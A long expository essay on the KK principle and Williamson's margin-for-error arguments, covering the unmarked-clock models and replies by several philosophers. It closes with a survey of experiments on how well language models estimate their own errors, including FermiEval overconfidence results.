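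Berker had considered a premise like Srinivasan's and rejected it. He thought that applying it repeatedly could imply that it is possible to feel as hot as if one were at the centre of the sun and still believe that one feels cold, which he doubted. Srinivasan replies that a series of similar cases can end in one very unlike the first. Long psychological priming might make somebody that confused about her own feelings. Such remote cases don't stop people from knowing how they feel on a normal day.

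One can also deny that knowledge requires safe belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example by Neta and Rohrbaugh. You pour a glass of pure water while the person next to you celebrates winning the lottery. She almost lost, and if she had, she would have slipped a tasteless poison into your glass. Neta and Rohrbaugh say that you know the water is pure, although your belief could easily have been false. According to the encyclopedia, this kind of reply is more likely to save KK than replies about the special nature of feelings. Berker, who is not trying to defend Williamson, says that in each such example it is unclear either that the person has knowledge or that the two cases are similar enough. That seems right about the water, since a case with a different lottery result and a poisoner is quite different from the actual one.

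### Feelings, and the facts that make a belief knowledge

Berker's main objection is that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may not be separate things. Suppose that a person who has considered the matter as carefully as she can will believe she feels cold only if she does. This link would be constitutive, meaning that it comes from what the feeling and the belief are rather than from good detection. Her belief could then not outlast the feeling in any possible case, so it would always be safe and the margin premise would lose its support. Berker doesn't claim to have shown that this link exists, but he thinks Williamson has to argue against it, since belief in such a link is typically why people regard feelings as luminous.

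This is a good objection to the argument about feeling cold, but it does little to help defend KK, because one can believe that one knows something without knowing it. The traveller with an out-of-date timetable believes that she knows when her train leaves, and she can't discover her mistake by thinking carefully about her own mind. The encyclopedia makes this point and adds that Weatherson and Conee, who defend the luminosity of feelings by identifying them with beliefs, grant that their defence is unlikely to save KK. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, allows that the margin argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge, but denies that it extends straightforwardly to belief.

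Berker concedes that a version of Williamson's argument works for conditions in the outside world, such as the temperature outdoors being below a certain value. He says that if someone stopped believing this exactly when the temperature reached that value, it would be a fortunate accident. Lena's knowledge is like the outdoor temperature in this respect, because whether her glimpse at noon still gives her knowledge at 1:40 depends partly on how long Jones usually runs, and her beliefs have no constitutive link to that.

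A defender of KK could say that a careful person's confidence fades along with her evidence, and that she stops knowing because she stops being sure. Her belief that Jones is in the park and her belief that she knows it might then end together. But an opponent can choose a Lena who is slightly overconfident, so that her confidence lasts longer than her knowledge. Replying that KK is only about careful people won't help much if "careful" has to mean that a person could not easily have been a minute late in noticing that she no longer knew.

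### Confidence that drops gradually

Williamson has a stricter version of the requirement that covers people whose beliefs end at exactly the right moment. On this version, a person doesn't know something if it is false in a very similar case where she is almost as confident of it, even if her confidence there falls just short of belief.

Berker tests this with an imaginary unit of felt cold called the freezon. A person's feelings go from 50 freezons at dawn to minus 50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls with them from 1 to 0. She counts as feeling cold above 30 freezons, and as believing it when her confidence is above 0.8, so the feeling and the belief end together. On Williamson's stricter version, at the last moment she feels cold, she doesn't know that she does. Berker finds this "daft", because her beliefs are as reliable as they could be. He compares her to a light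 that should turn red when a room gets warmer than a certain temperature. No real light changes colour instantly, but we could still rely on it.

Srinivasan answers that such a person is not very well calibrated. Henry watches glasses fill with water, and his confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the share of the glass that is full. So he is 20% confident that a glass is at least half full even when it is only a fifth full. Henrietta is a better judge. She watches glasses drain, and her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway mark, then rises steeply to the 80% she needs for belief. But when the glass is 49% empty, she is 79% confident of something false, and would sometimes act on it. Srinivasan thinks this undermines her claim to know, a moment later, that the glass is at least half empty.

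In another of Srinivasan's examples, Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns, but only those in the front row are real. She is 70% confident that the ones in front are barns, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident about the ones in back. Srinivasan finds it odd to say that Mirra knows that the ones in front are barns. It is odd, but this may be because the threshold for belief is so low, since most people wouldn't say that someone knows something she is only 70% sure of.

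A creature whose confidence jumped from 0 to 80% at the right moment would meet even the stricter requirement, and Srinivasan grants that various conditions could be luminous for it. But people's confidence doesn't jump like that. The dispute about confidence matters less for KK than for feelings, because an opponent of KK who can use the slightly overconfident Lena can point to an ordinary false belief and doesn't need the stricter requirement.

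### A margin at one level only

Ramachandran's defence of KK is more direct. He argues that three strategies taken from Williamson's book fail to show that KK is false even in the most favourable circumstances, and that the failure of the last one gives positive reason to think KK holds in those circumstances. He doesn't defend KK without restriction, since his earlier paper *Anti-luminosity* (2009) rejects Williamson's argument about feeling cold but gives a counterexample to the luminosity of knowing.

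In the later paper, Ramachandran notes that one can deny the margin principle for second-order knowledge and still accept the first-order one, which he calls "much more compelling". On this view, Lena can know at 1:40 that she knows where Jones is, even though at 1:41 she no longer knows where he is.

This combination is consistent, as in Bonnay and Égré's model, where Magoo satisfies KK and has a 20-inch margin at every height. At a height where he can only just exclude 645 inches, he knows that he can exclude it, but he couldn't if the tree were an inch shorter. He therefore has no margin for second-order knowledge.

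Ramachandran suggests that Dokic and Égré's distinction between perceptual and non-perceptual knowledge might explain why knowledge would have a margin at one level and not at the next. That distinction was a good reply when the margin principle rested on Magoo's poor eyesight, but here the principle rests on safe belief, which is a requirement on knowledge in general. Even Lena's first-order knowledge comes from memory and a guess at the time, not from perception.

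So the defender must either exempt second-order knowledge from the requirement or show that beliefs about one's own knowledge always meet it. Srinivasan discusses philosophers who make this exemption for feelings, holding that knowing one's own feelings is not a cognitive achievement and needn't be reliable in the way other knowledge is. It is harder to say this about knowing that one knows where Jones is, because the belief that one knows this can be false for reasons that have nothing to do with one's mind.

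### Knowledge that never runs out of levels

If every condition has a margin of this kind, we have to give up more than KK. Say that Lena *endlessly* knows that Jones is in the park if she knows it, knows that she knows it, and so on at every level. Goldstein, in *Iterated Knowledge*, calls this omega knowledge and holds that it is luminous, assuming that someone who knows infinitely many things also knows whatever follows from all of them together. Suppose Lena endlessly knows at noon that Jones is in the park. Applied minute by minute, the margin premise for endless knowledge then implies that she still endlessly knows it at three o'clock, when she doesn't know it at all. So either she didn't endlessly know it at noon, or the margin premise is false for this condition.

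The same reasoning applies to nearly anything a person could gradually stop knowing. Those who accept the margin premise at every level must conclude that nobody knows such a thing, knows that they know it, and so on without end, and Williamson's followers do conclude this. With each further "I know that", Lena would lose some time, just as Magoo lost 20 inches.

Goldstein thinks this can't be right. Suppose people may drive home only if they are sober. Being sober after two beers without knowing it isn't enough, because driving would be too risky. If that is because people must know that they meet any requirement, they must also know that they know, and so on. Without endless knowledge, nobody would ever be permitted to drive home. Goldstein considers the reply that the risk of not knowing shrinks with each level until it stops mattering, but he observes that "it's raining, but I don't know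 that I know that I know it" doesn't sound any better than the shorter versions.

Goldstein doesn't conclude that KK is true. A nervous examinee may reliably give the year of Queen Elizabeth's death while believing that she is only guessing, and Goldstein says that she knows the year without knowing that she does. He looks for principles weaker than KK that still allow endless knowledge, in which someone knows p, knows that they know it, and so on. According to one such principle, anyone who knows that they know p has endless knowledge of it. But this principle conflicts with a margin for third-order knowledge just as KK conflicts with one for second-order knowledge, so Goldstein too must deny a margin somewhere.

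Goldstein accepts that knowledge requires safe belief but rejects the step from safe belief to a fixed margin. To derive a margin for trees, one must add that if a tree is 100 feet tall and you believe that it isn't 99, it could easily have been 99 feet tall while you believed the same. He denies that this is always so, because he doesn't think that everything that happens in similar cases could easily have happened.

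One of his reasons comes from an example in which Betty bets a hundred dollars on heads. The coin lands heads at noon, but she won't see the result until one. At noon she doesn't know whether she will be sad when she sees it, so she could easily be sad. Since the coin did land heads, if she were sad, she would be sad about winning. But she knows at noon that she won't be sad about winning, so that could not easily happen. The view that Goldstein rejects implies that it could, because it holds that whatever would be the case if an easy possibility came about is an easy possibility too.

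He prefers to say that a belief is safe if it is true in every situation that is as *normal* as one's own. Suppose that a minute after Lena stops knowing where Jones is, she still thinks she knows. That case may be less normal than her actual one, since her judgement is working less well there. If so, it doesn't make her actual belief unsafe.

Whether this rescues KK depends on whether small differences in normality matter. Goldstein describes a model by Beddor and Pavese in which one knows that one's situation is at least as normal as it actually is. KK holds in this model, because in any situation at least that normal one would know at least as much. In a model by Goodman and Salow, one knows only that one's situation isn't *significantly* less normal than it is. Small differences then add up, as they do with heights, and KK fails again. A defender of KK needs the first kind of model, and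 so has to treat a judgement that lags by one minute as abnormal enough to ignore, which is difficult to believe when the woman has no watch.

None of these replies depends on whether Lena knows her margin. Stalnaker answered the argument about the tree by finding an instance of the margin principle that Magoo doesn't know. The derivation about Lena goes through even if she knows no instance of the principle. Sharon and Spectre stopped Magoo from using his knowledge of his eyesight more than once, but Lena uses no such knowledge. Denying the known-margin premise therefore doesn't answer this argument, and a defender of KK has to deny that second-order knowledge has a margin.

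## The unmarked clock: models in which the margin is known automatically, and models in which it is not

Denying that second-order knowledge has a margin doesn't by itself answer another of Williamson's arguments, in which he models what an observer can and can't tell apart and checks whether KK holds in the model. His standard example is a clock.

The clock has a round, unmarked dial and a single hand, which can point at any of a large number of evenly spaced positions. Nora looks at it from some distance and has no other information about where the hand is. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) gives the simplest model. A situation is a position of the hand, and Nora can't tell two positions apart if they are at most h steps from each other, where h is the same all round the dial.

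Suppose there are 60 positions and h is 5. If the hand is at 20, Nora knows only that it is somewhere from 15 to 25. For all she knows, it is at 21. If it were, she would know only that it is somewhere from 16 to 26, so she wouldn't know that it is from 15 to 25. Therefore, when the hand is at 20, she knows that it is from 15 to 25 but doesn't know that she knows it, and KK fails.

Williamson originally used the clock to argue for a more drastic conclusion, that someone can know something even though it is almost certain on her own evidence that she doesn't. Wherever the hand points, Nora is left with eleven positions centred on it, so she knows "from 15 to 25" only when the hand is at exactly 20. That is one of the eleven positions she can't exclude, so if they are equally likely on her evidence, the probability that she knows it is 1 in 11. If the dial has 6,000 positions and her eyesight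 stays the same, h becomes 500 and the probability falls to 1 in 1,001. She can know that the probability is this low, because it is equally low wherever the hand points. A stricter standard for knowledge doesn't avoid this result, since it only makes h larger.

### A margin that comes with the model

In models of this kind, an agent knows whatever is true in every accessible situation. In every situation, Nora can't rule out positions within five steps of the hand. So she knows that her margin is five steps, knows that she knows it, and so on without end. She has this knowledge because Williamson gave every situation the same h, though nobody listed it among the premises.

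Williamson admits this in his paper on rotational symmetry, where he writes that "the observer in effect knows the exact length of the interval of indiscriminability". In the earlier paper, he calls it a gross idealisation that the observer always knows exactly *how much* she knows, though never exactly *what* she knows. The idealisation would be literally true if an oracle told Nora the value of h but not the time.

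The simple clock therefore adds little to the argument about the tree. The model assumes both closure and the known-margin premise, and Nora knows that the hand is not opposite its actual position, so KK must fail. Anyone who answered the first argument by denying that Magoo knows his margin will say that this model does not describe any real agent.

Oddly, the hand is also always exactly in the middle of the range Nora is left with, so in one sense her eyes are perfect and she doesn't realise it. David Christensen and Adam Elga have each used the clock to attack a principle about how confident a rational person should be, given her opinion of how confident it is rational to be. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that both arguments ignore the difference between random and systematic error, which matters because an ideal agent should be subject only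 to random error.

Williamson does loosen the model in the earlier paper, by letting the margin differ between situations. Suppose again that the hand is at 20 and the margin is 5, so Nora knows that the hand is from 15 to 25. For all she knows, the hand is at 21 and her margin is 4. In that case she could narrow the hand's position to 17 to 25, so she would still know that it is from 15 to 25. A smaller margin can help her to know that she knows. But if her margin were 6, she could only narrow the position to a range of thirteen, wherever the hand was. She then wouldn't know that it is from 15 to 25, a range of only eleven. Williamson assumes that a margin above 5 is as likely as one below it. If the margin is exactly 5, the chance that she knows the hand is from 15 to 25 is 1 in 11, as before. Her overall chance of knowing this is therefore at most one half, so KK still fails even though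 Nora is unsure how wide her margin is.

He was not content with this, because such a model also has to specify how precisely Nora knows her margin, how precisely she knows *that*, and so on, and he could find no way of choosing these numbers that wasn't arbitrary. (He also has a model with separate real and apparent positions of the hand, the one Salow adapted for the count of people in a lecture room. In that model, too, Nora gets a lower bound on her margin for free.)

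### Turning the dial

The paper on rotational symmetry, which came later, avoids choosing any numbers. Williamson proves that KK fails in every model that meets five constraints. A situation can now include anything about Nora as well as the position of the hand, so many situations may share the same position. In plain words, the constraints are:

- **Turning.** For any rotation of the dial, every situation has a turned counterpart, which is just like it except that the hand, and whatever depends on the hand's position, has turned by that angle.
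- **Nearness.** If Nora can't exclude a counterpart of her situation turned by some angle, she can't exclude one turned by a smaller angle either, in either direction.
- **Invariance.** Turning two situations by the same angle makes no difference to whether one is accessible from the other.
- **Some knowledge.** In some realistic situation, call it z, there is a position where Nora knows the hand is not.
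- **Some ignorance.** In z, there is at least one turned counterpart of z, other than z itself, that Nora can't exclude.

The symmetry applies to the model as a whole, so Nora need not judge every position on the dial equally well. She may judge positions near 12 and 6 better than those near 3 and 9, as long as the model also contains a situation, possibly a far-fetched one, in which she judges positions near 3 and 9 better.

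In a numerical version of the proof, the hand points straight up in z. Nora knows that it isn't pointing right, 90 degrees further on, but she can't rule out z2, the counterpart of z turned by 2 degrees. Similarly, z4 is the counterpart turned by 4 degrees, and so on.

1. z2 is accessible from z. (Some ignorance.)
2. z4 is accessible from z2, z6 from z4, and so on up to z90 from z88. (Invariance, turning line 1 by 2 degrees at a time.)
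3. Suppose that accessibility is transitive. Then z90 is accessible from z.
4. In z90 the hand points right. But in z, Nora knows that it doesn't. So accessibility is not transitive.

If the undetectable angle doesn't divide 90 evenly, we can pick a smaller angle that does, and by nearness Nora can't detect that one either.

So KK fails somewhere in this model. Williamson also shows that it fails in z, the realistic situation. There, Nora knows that the hand isn't pointing right. But putting "she knows that" in front of this claim 45 times gives a false claim, because a chain of 45 steps leads from z to z90. So somewhere between the first "she knows that" and the 45th, she knows something without knowing that she knows it.

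The constraints are weaker than they may look. Williamson shows that if we start with any model of this kind in which knowledge is factive, and pair each of its situations with each position of a clock hand, the resulting model satisfies all five. Zoe, for example, could glance at a clock while she listens to the hen. She would still satisfy KK about the hen, but not about the hand. This helps answer the worry that the constraints assume some doubtful general principle about knowledge. But it doesn't settle whether Nora has to know her margin, because Williamson's construction uses the same margin for the clock in every situation, so Zoe would know that margin too.

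### Dull eyes and sharp eyes

In a small example, a situation consists of a position of the clock's hand and a type of eyesight, dull or sharp. When Nora's eyes are dull, she can't rule out any situation in which the hand is within 10 degrees of its actual position, whether her eyes are dull or sharp in that situation. When her eyes are sharp, she can rule out every situation except the actual one.

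| Constraint | Why the example satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Turning | Turn the hand and leave the eyesight alone. |
| Nearness | If her eyes are dull, the dull situations she can't exclude are those up to 10 degrees away. If they are sharp, she can't exclude the actual situation, and that is all. |
| Invariance | What she can exclude depends on her eyesight and on the angle between the two hands, and turning both situations changes neither. |
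| Some knowledge | With dull eyes, she knows that the hand isn't pointing the opposite way. |
| Some ignorance | With dull eyes, she can't exclude a dull situation in which the hand is 10 degrees further on. |

The last two constraints apply only to z, so it doesn't matter that sharp Nora violates the last one.

Suppose that Nora's eyes are dull and the hand points straight up. For all she knows, her eyes are sharp, in which case she would know exactly where the hand is and have no margin. So she doesn't know that her margin is above zero. In the terms of the argument about the tree, take any position x that she hasn't excluded and any other position y, however close to x. For all she knows, the hand is at x and her eyes are sharp, in which case she knows that it isn't at y. So she can't know the conditional "if the hand is at x, I don't know that it isn't at y". Nora therefore doesn't know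 any instance of the margin principle that isn't trivially true, whereas Magoo, in Stalnaker's interview, was ignorant of only one.

KK fails for her anyway, because she knows that the hand is within 10 degrees of the top without knowing that she knows it. For all she knows, the hand is 10 degrees past the top and her eyesight is poor. If so, she couldn't rule out that it is 20 degrees past, and she wouldn't know that it is within 10.

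So in these models, KK can fail without the agent knowing even a lower bound on her margin. It is enough that she has a margin and can't rule out a situation in which the hand is turned slightly and her margin is the same. Williamson's derivation about the tree can't refute KK for an agent who doesn't know her margin, but KK may still be false of her.

The example is unrealistic, since nobody with ordinary eyes seriously wonders whether their eyesight is perfect. It makes Nora's ignorance as extreme as possible to show that the failure of KK doesn't depend on her self-knowledge. In a more realistic version, sharp Nora has a margin of 1 degree instead of none, so dull Nora knows that her margin is at least 1 degree but not whether it is more. All five constraints still hold, and KK fails in the same way.

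A defender of KK has to reject one of the constraints, most naturally "some ignorance". In Dutant's grid of heights and estimates, for instance, rotating a situation would rotate the estimate along with the hand. Since the observer knows her estimate, she can rule out every rotated counterpart of her situation, however small the rotation. Williamson thinks she could not do this, because neither eyesight nor introspection is sensitive to arbitrarily small differences.

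### Evidence with a margin nobody has read off

Bjorndahl and Özgün (2019), in *Uncertainty About Evidence*, also discuss a clock whose observer doesn't know her margin. They distinguish between what someone's evidence in fact entails and what she knows. A look at the clock seems to show that the minute hand is somewhere on the right-hand side, between 0 and 30 minutes. At each position there, the evidence entails that the hand is within a range that extends to both sides of its true position. In the richer of their two versions, the range is 30μ minutes wide, where μ is a number between 0 and 1, and the look gives no information about μ.

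Suppose the hand is at 15 and μ is 0.3. The range runs from 10.5 to 19.5, so the evidence rules out 10. But the evidence leaves open that the hand is at 15 and μ is 0.4, in which case the range would run from 9 to 21 and the evidence would not rule out 10. So the evidence rules out 10 without entailing that it does.

The hand is at 15 in both cases, and only the margin differs. If people know whatever their evidence in fact entails, ignorance of the margin is enough by itself to make KK fail. This should worry defenders of KK who hoped that such ignorance would protect the principle.

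Bjorndahl and Özgün don't treat the two as the same. On their definition, someone knows p only if p follows from her evidence on every interpretation of it, whatever the position of the hand and the value of μ. KK holds for this kind of knowledge. The observer also always knows what she doesn't know, which is more than KK requires. But she knows only that the hand is somewhere between 0 and 30. She would know this even if the hand were a thousandth of a minute past the top, so she could then tell its position from the top itself. This is like the case of the Magoo who sorted heights into bands, with a boundary at the top of the dial.

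Their definition also assumes that she knows what evidence she has. Bjorndahl and Özgün defend this with the example of a measuring device that displays 11.1. Its user may not know its margin of error, whether anyone has calibrated it, or even what it measures, but she knows that it reads 11.1. The assumption is reasonable for a number on a display, but the two sides disagree about whether it is reasonable for the way a clock looks to someone.

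### States that carry information

Daniel Greco, in a 2014 article, and Stalnaker defend KK with an account of knowledge based on the flow of information, which goes back to Fred Dretske. Roughly, a kitchen thermometer that reads 80 carries the information that the water is at about 80 degrees, because the water is at about 80 degrees whenever the thermometer reads 80 and is working normally. Likewise, Nora's state after looking at the clock carries the information that the hand is in a certain arc if, necessarily, the hand is in that arc whenever she is in that state and conditions are normal. When conditions are in fact normal, this puts her in a position to know that the hand is in the arc, even if she knows nothing about how her state is connected with the hand.

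The argument for KK starts from the connection between Nora's state and the arc, which is necessary in the broadest sense and therefore necessarily necessary. So whenever she is in that state and conditions are normal, she is also in a position to know that the hand is in the arc. Her state therefore carries the information that she knows this. When conditions are abnormal, she knows nothing, at least on the simplest version of the view, so KK holds trivially.

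Williamson first objects to the role of normality in the argument for KK, because what is normal can change. It is now normal for women to vote, but there must have been a time when this had only just become normal, and it wasn't yet normal *for it to be normal*. What counts as normal lighting or eyesight can change in the same way. If "normal" means "normal by the standards of the situation in question", then Nora's conditions may be normal although it is not normal for them to be, and the argument fails. A defender can reply by applying the standard of Nora's actual situation to every situation. Williamson thinks a fixed standard gives the wrong results in situations where other things are normal, but he grants it for the sake of argument when he discusses the clock.

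His other objection is more serious. Nora's state trivially carries the information that she is in it, so on this view she is in a position to know exactly which state she is in. Suppose that turning the clock by 1 degree would leave her state unchanged. By symmetry, each further degree would also leave it unchanged, so her state would be the same wherever the hand pointed, and she would learn nothing by looking. Defenders of the view don't want that, so they have to say that every turn, however slight, would change her state. But then she is in a position to know of arbitrarily small differences in her own state, even though her eyes can't detect far larger differences on the dial.

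Williamson asks us to imagine a mechanism that puts a perfectly accurate image of the clock face in Nora's brain. Her state would then carry exact information about where the hand is, but she would still have to read the image, and that could be as hard as reading the clock. A person's bodily state likewise carries exact information about their blood pressure, but they still need a cuff to measure it.

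The view also implies that in normal conditions Nora knows exactly what she *doesn't* know, including the precise ends of the arc. Allowing degrees of normality softens this, since she then has this complete self-knowledge only when conditions are as normal as possible. But even in less normal conditions, she still can't rule out that she has it. This seems wrong, because a reliable psychologist could tell her that there is something she doesn't know and doesn't know that she doesn't know, even if he didn't say what it was.

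A defender of KK might answer that Nora's brain has finitely many states, so some turns of the hand are too small to change its state. This gives up the symmetry between positions of the hand. Williamson calls such moves ad hoc, but that seems harsh, since a brain need not be as symmetrical as a clock face. However, we can restore the symmetry by varying her brain along with the hand. Suppose her eyes sort positions into twelve sectors of 30 degrees, and she is in a different state for each sector. We can add situations in which the sector boundaries have turned by the same small angle as the hand. If Nora can't detect such a turn, and the other constraints hold, Williamson's proof applies and KK fails. If she can always detect it, she knows to any degree of precision where her own boundaries are.

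The defender can also say that the account is only about which information is available to Nora. If she can't read her own state, that is a limitation like being bad at logic, and the debate idealises such limitations away anyway. This position is consistent, but Williamson replies that it makes the flow of information less important than how Nora extracts knowledge from a state. The question is then whether Nora, if she can extract the knowledge that the hand is in the arc, can also extract the knowledge that she knows it. He calls this "depressingly close to the original question", and he seems to be right.

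### Basing a belief on one's knowledge

Das and Salow take a route that doesn't require Nora to know which state she is in. They start from the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea about how people learn what they believe. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by considering whether there will be one, not by examining your mind. Alex Byrne turned this into rules of inference, including "If p, believe that you know that p". Das and Salow give the example of someone packing for a holiday who wonders whether to take an address book for sending postcards. She goes through her friends' addresses one by one, sees that she has them all, and concludes that she knows where everyone lives.

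They distinguish following this rule, which requires knowing p, from merely trying to follow it, which requires only believing p. Anyone who follows the rule knows p, so the belief she forms is true. This holds whether or not she has any idea how precise her eyesight is.

As with Lena, the difficulty is that someone's belief that they know something may be true but not safe. Das and Salow's Magoo can misjudge a tree's height by up to 5 inches. Looking at a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall and concludes that he knows this. But he could easily have concluded that he knew the same of a 98-inch tree, and he would have been wrong about knowing it.

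Das and Salow reply that whether a belief is safe depends on its basis, the way the person formed it. If I hear the doorbell and conclude that someone is at the door, it doesn't matter that somebody might instead have told me so by mistake, because that belief would have had a different basis. The basis of Magoo's belief could be that he *follows* the rule or that he *tries* to follow it. If it is that he follows it, his belief in the case with the 98-inch tree has a different basis and doesn't count against him.

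To decide what Magoo's belief is based on, Das and Salow look at ordinary deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep had very nearly escaped, and if it had, somebody would have stopped her from looking and falsely told her that there was a sheep. Surely she knows that there is a sheep or a cow. But if her belief were based only on trying to apply the rule for "or", it would be unsafe, since she could easily have applied the same rule to the false report. So it must be based on her applying the rule to something she *knew*. Das and Salow think that we should treat all rules of inference alike, and conclude that Magoo's belief is also based on his applying his rule to something he knew.

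A third option is to include where the premise came from in the basis. The woman's basis would then be applying the rule to a belief she got by looking. This gives the right result in the sheep case, and it means that Magoo's belief that he knows is unsafe, because he would also have got his belief about the 98-inch tree by looking. Das and Salow reject the option because a basis should help explain why the belief is true without irrelevant detail. A good explanation of why a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin leaves out its exact starting point and speed, and it is equally irrelevant that the woman saw the sheep instead of hearing about it from someone reliable. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the point about good explanations is plausible but not strong enough to support KK on its own.

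Das and Salow acknowledge that their positive argument that Magoo's belief is safe depends on treating all rules of inference alike. Without that premise, they have shown only that there is a gap in the argument that the belief isn't safe. They contrast their approach with that of Greco and Stalnaker, who try to show that whoever is reliable is also reliably reliable. Das and Salow don't need this, because on their view one can reliably believe that one is reliable even if one's reliability could easily have lapsed.

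Williamson's objection is that sameness of basis is transitive, since it is a kind of identity. On the clock, this leads to the same dilemma as with Nora's states. Either her beliefs have the same basis wherever the hand points, or the slightest turn changes the basis. A belief formed with the hand 1 degree further on should be relevant to whether hers is safe, and a belief formed with the hand 180 degrees further on should not. No transitive relation can achieve this unless it treats some part of the dial as special. Williamson, who calls talk of bases "a Trojan horse for transitivity", suggests replacing sameness of basis with similarity, which isn't transitive. He points out that Das and Salow slip into the language of similarity when they motivate sameness of basis, for instance in the phrase "very different basis". But if similarity replaces sameness, Nora may know something in her actual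 situation and not know it in a similar one, so the argument for KK fails.

A defender can answer the first half of this. Das and Salow call a belief safe if the person couldn't *easily* have formed a false one on the same basis. The word "easily" already excludes cases in which the hand is 180 degrees further on, so beliefs about the whole dial can share a basis, such as looking at the clock. Sameness of basis doesn't have to exclude those cases, because nearness does, and nearness need not be transitive.

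The other half is harder because it concerns Nora's belief that she knows. In the simple clock, with 60 positions and the hand at 20, Nora knows that the hand is from 15 to 25 and concludes that she knows it. In that model, 20 is the only position at which she knows that the hand is in that range. So if the basis of her belief is that she inferred it from this knowledge, she could not have had a belief with that basis at any other position, and the belief is safe because there is no other case to compare it with. But at 21 she might be just as sure that the hand is from 15 to 25, and just as sure that she knows it, and be wrong that she knows it.

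Das and Salow foresee that this will look like a trick. They reply that people can base beliefs about their minds on the very states those beliefs are about, and that such beliefs are bound to be safe. This is convincing for the belief that one *believes* something, because the belief is in one's mind to be used. But whether a belief is also knowledge depends on where the hand is. If Nora reasons only from her belief, her conclusion that she knows could easily have been false. Das and Salow say that whether to treat her as reasoning from her belief or from her knowledge depends on how willing one is to explain what people think and do by what they know, rather than by what they believe. Williamson argues for explanations by knowledge in *Knowledge and its Limits*, which makes it awkward for him to insist that Nora can reason only from her belief.

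## Language models asked how far off their estimates may be

In all the arguments so far, the philosopher decides how much Magoo or Nora knows about their own eyesight. With a language model, which is a program trained to continue text, we can learn something by experiment about how well it estimates its own errors. Many language models accept images, so an experimenter can show one a photograph of a tree and ask how tall the tree is and how far off the answer may be. She can then compare the model's estimate of its error with the actual error.

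### Measuring a model's margin from outside

The obvious way to measure a model's error is to collect many of its estimates of quantities whose true values the experimenter knows. If nine out of ten of its estimates of tree heights fall within 40 inches of the truth, its error at the 90% level is 40 inches. The scientist measured his own guesses in the same way, and both measurements show only how far the estimates are from the truth.

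Another method comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. The experimenter asks which of two quantities is larger, making them more alike until the answers are little better than guesses. The difference at that point is the discrimination threshold. It often grows in proportion to the quantity, so researchers express it as a fraction of that quantity, called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 100 from 120, or 1,000 from 1,200.

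*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured Weber fractions for numbers in three small open models. The questions mixed formats, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", so that the models couldn't just compare digits. The Weber fraction was 0.20 for Llama-3-8B and 0.18 for Qwen-2.5-7B, both within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, and 0.53 for Mistral-7B. These figures are rough, with 95% intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

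A single threshold also describes these models less well than it describes an eye. Llama was right on 75% of pairs that differed by only 5%, but wrong on about 11% of pairs in which one number was three times the other. A margin of error alone would not explain so many mistakes on pairs that far apart. When the same model compared plain digits, it was right 99.9% of the time, so its threshold depends on how the question presents the numbers.

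With images, the wording of the question matters too. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) showed models striped patterns of varying contrast and asked whether they could detect a pattern. It defined the threshold as the contrast at which a model says yes half the time, and computed it separately for every prompt. A model inclined to say yes will seem more sensitive to contrast on this measure.

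A model's estimates can also be biased in one direction. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B which of two circles was larger, the one above or the one below. By their estimate, it would choose "below" only about one time in eight when the circles were the same size. The models' scores for the possible answers are always the same for the same image, so showing one image repeatedly reveals no spread. The researchers instead made many images with the same difference in size or contrast but different positions and visual noise. As in Dutant's grid, the true value stays the same while the estimate varies.

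*Counting Circuits* (2026) reports the measurement that comes closest to Williamson's question. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL 7B a single image and asked whether it contained a given number of objects, repeating the question for one number after another. The numbers to which the model answers yes form an unbroken run, which they call the "Yes Band". Suppose that for a picture of 30 dots the band runs from 27 to 34. These are roughly the counts that the model has not excluded. It accepts 34 and rejects 35, but this doesn't show that it can tell 34 dots from 35, since the band might lie elsewhere for another picture of 30 dots. Stalnaker made the same point about the edge of Magoo's range.

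### What a stated range claims

A model states its own margin of error most directly by giving a range and a percentage, for example "from 646 to 686 inches, with 90% confidence". Testing for overconfidence takes many such ranges, because even good 90% ranges miss the true value one time in ten. *Coverage* is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. If a model judges its own error correctly, its 90% ranges should have about 90% coverage.

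A forecaster can achieve high coverage just by giving very wide ranges, such as zero to a billion inches for the height of a tree. Researchers therefore also use a score, where lower is better, that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the truth. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the truth and the nearest end of the range. A range from 100 to 120 scores 20 if the truth is 110, and 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 if the truth is 125. A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by giving the 90% range she actually believes.

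### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test built from questions in the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many feet of wrapping it would take to label enough soup cans to fill an Olympic swimming pool. The answer is given as an exponent of ten, here 6 for a million. The researchers used 500 questions to develop corrections for overconfidence and another 500 for testing. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which the paper calls Grok-3-mini in the text and grok-4-fast-non-reasoning in the results. These models were overconfident, as were three open models.

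The prompt asked for two whole numbers, L and U, such that the true value lay between 10 to the power L and 10 to the power U with a stated confidence of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Confidence requested | Coverage of the ranges it stated | Coverage of ranges built from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
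| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Someone who knew their own margin of error would give a much wider range at 99% confidence than at 90%, but the middle column hardly changes when GPT-4o-mini is asked for more confidence.

The last column uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. The researchers asked the model for a single whole number, recorded the probability it assigned to each number, and collected the most probable numbers until their combined probability reached the requested level. The resulting ranges are still too narrow at 95% and 99%, but much better than the ranges the same model writes out.

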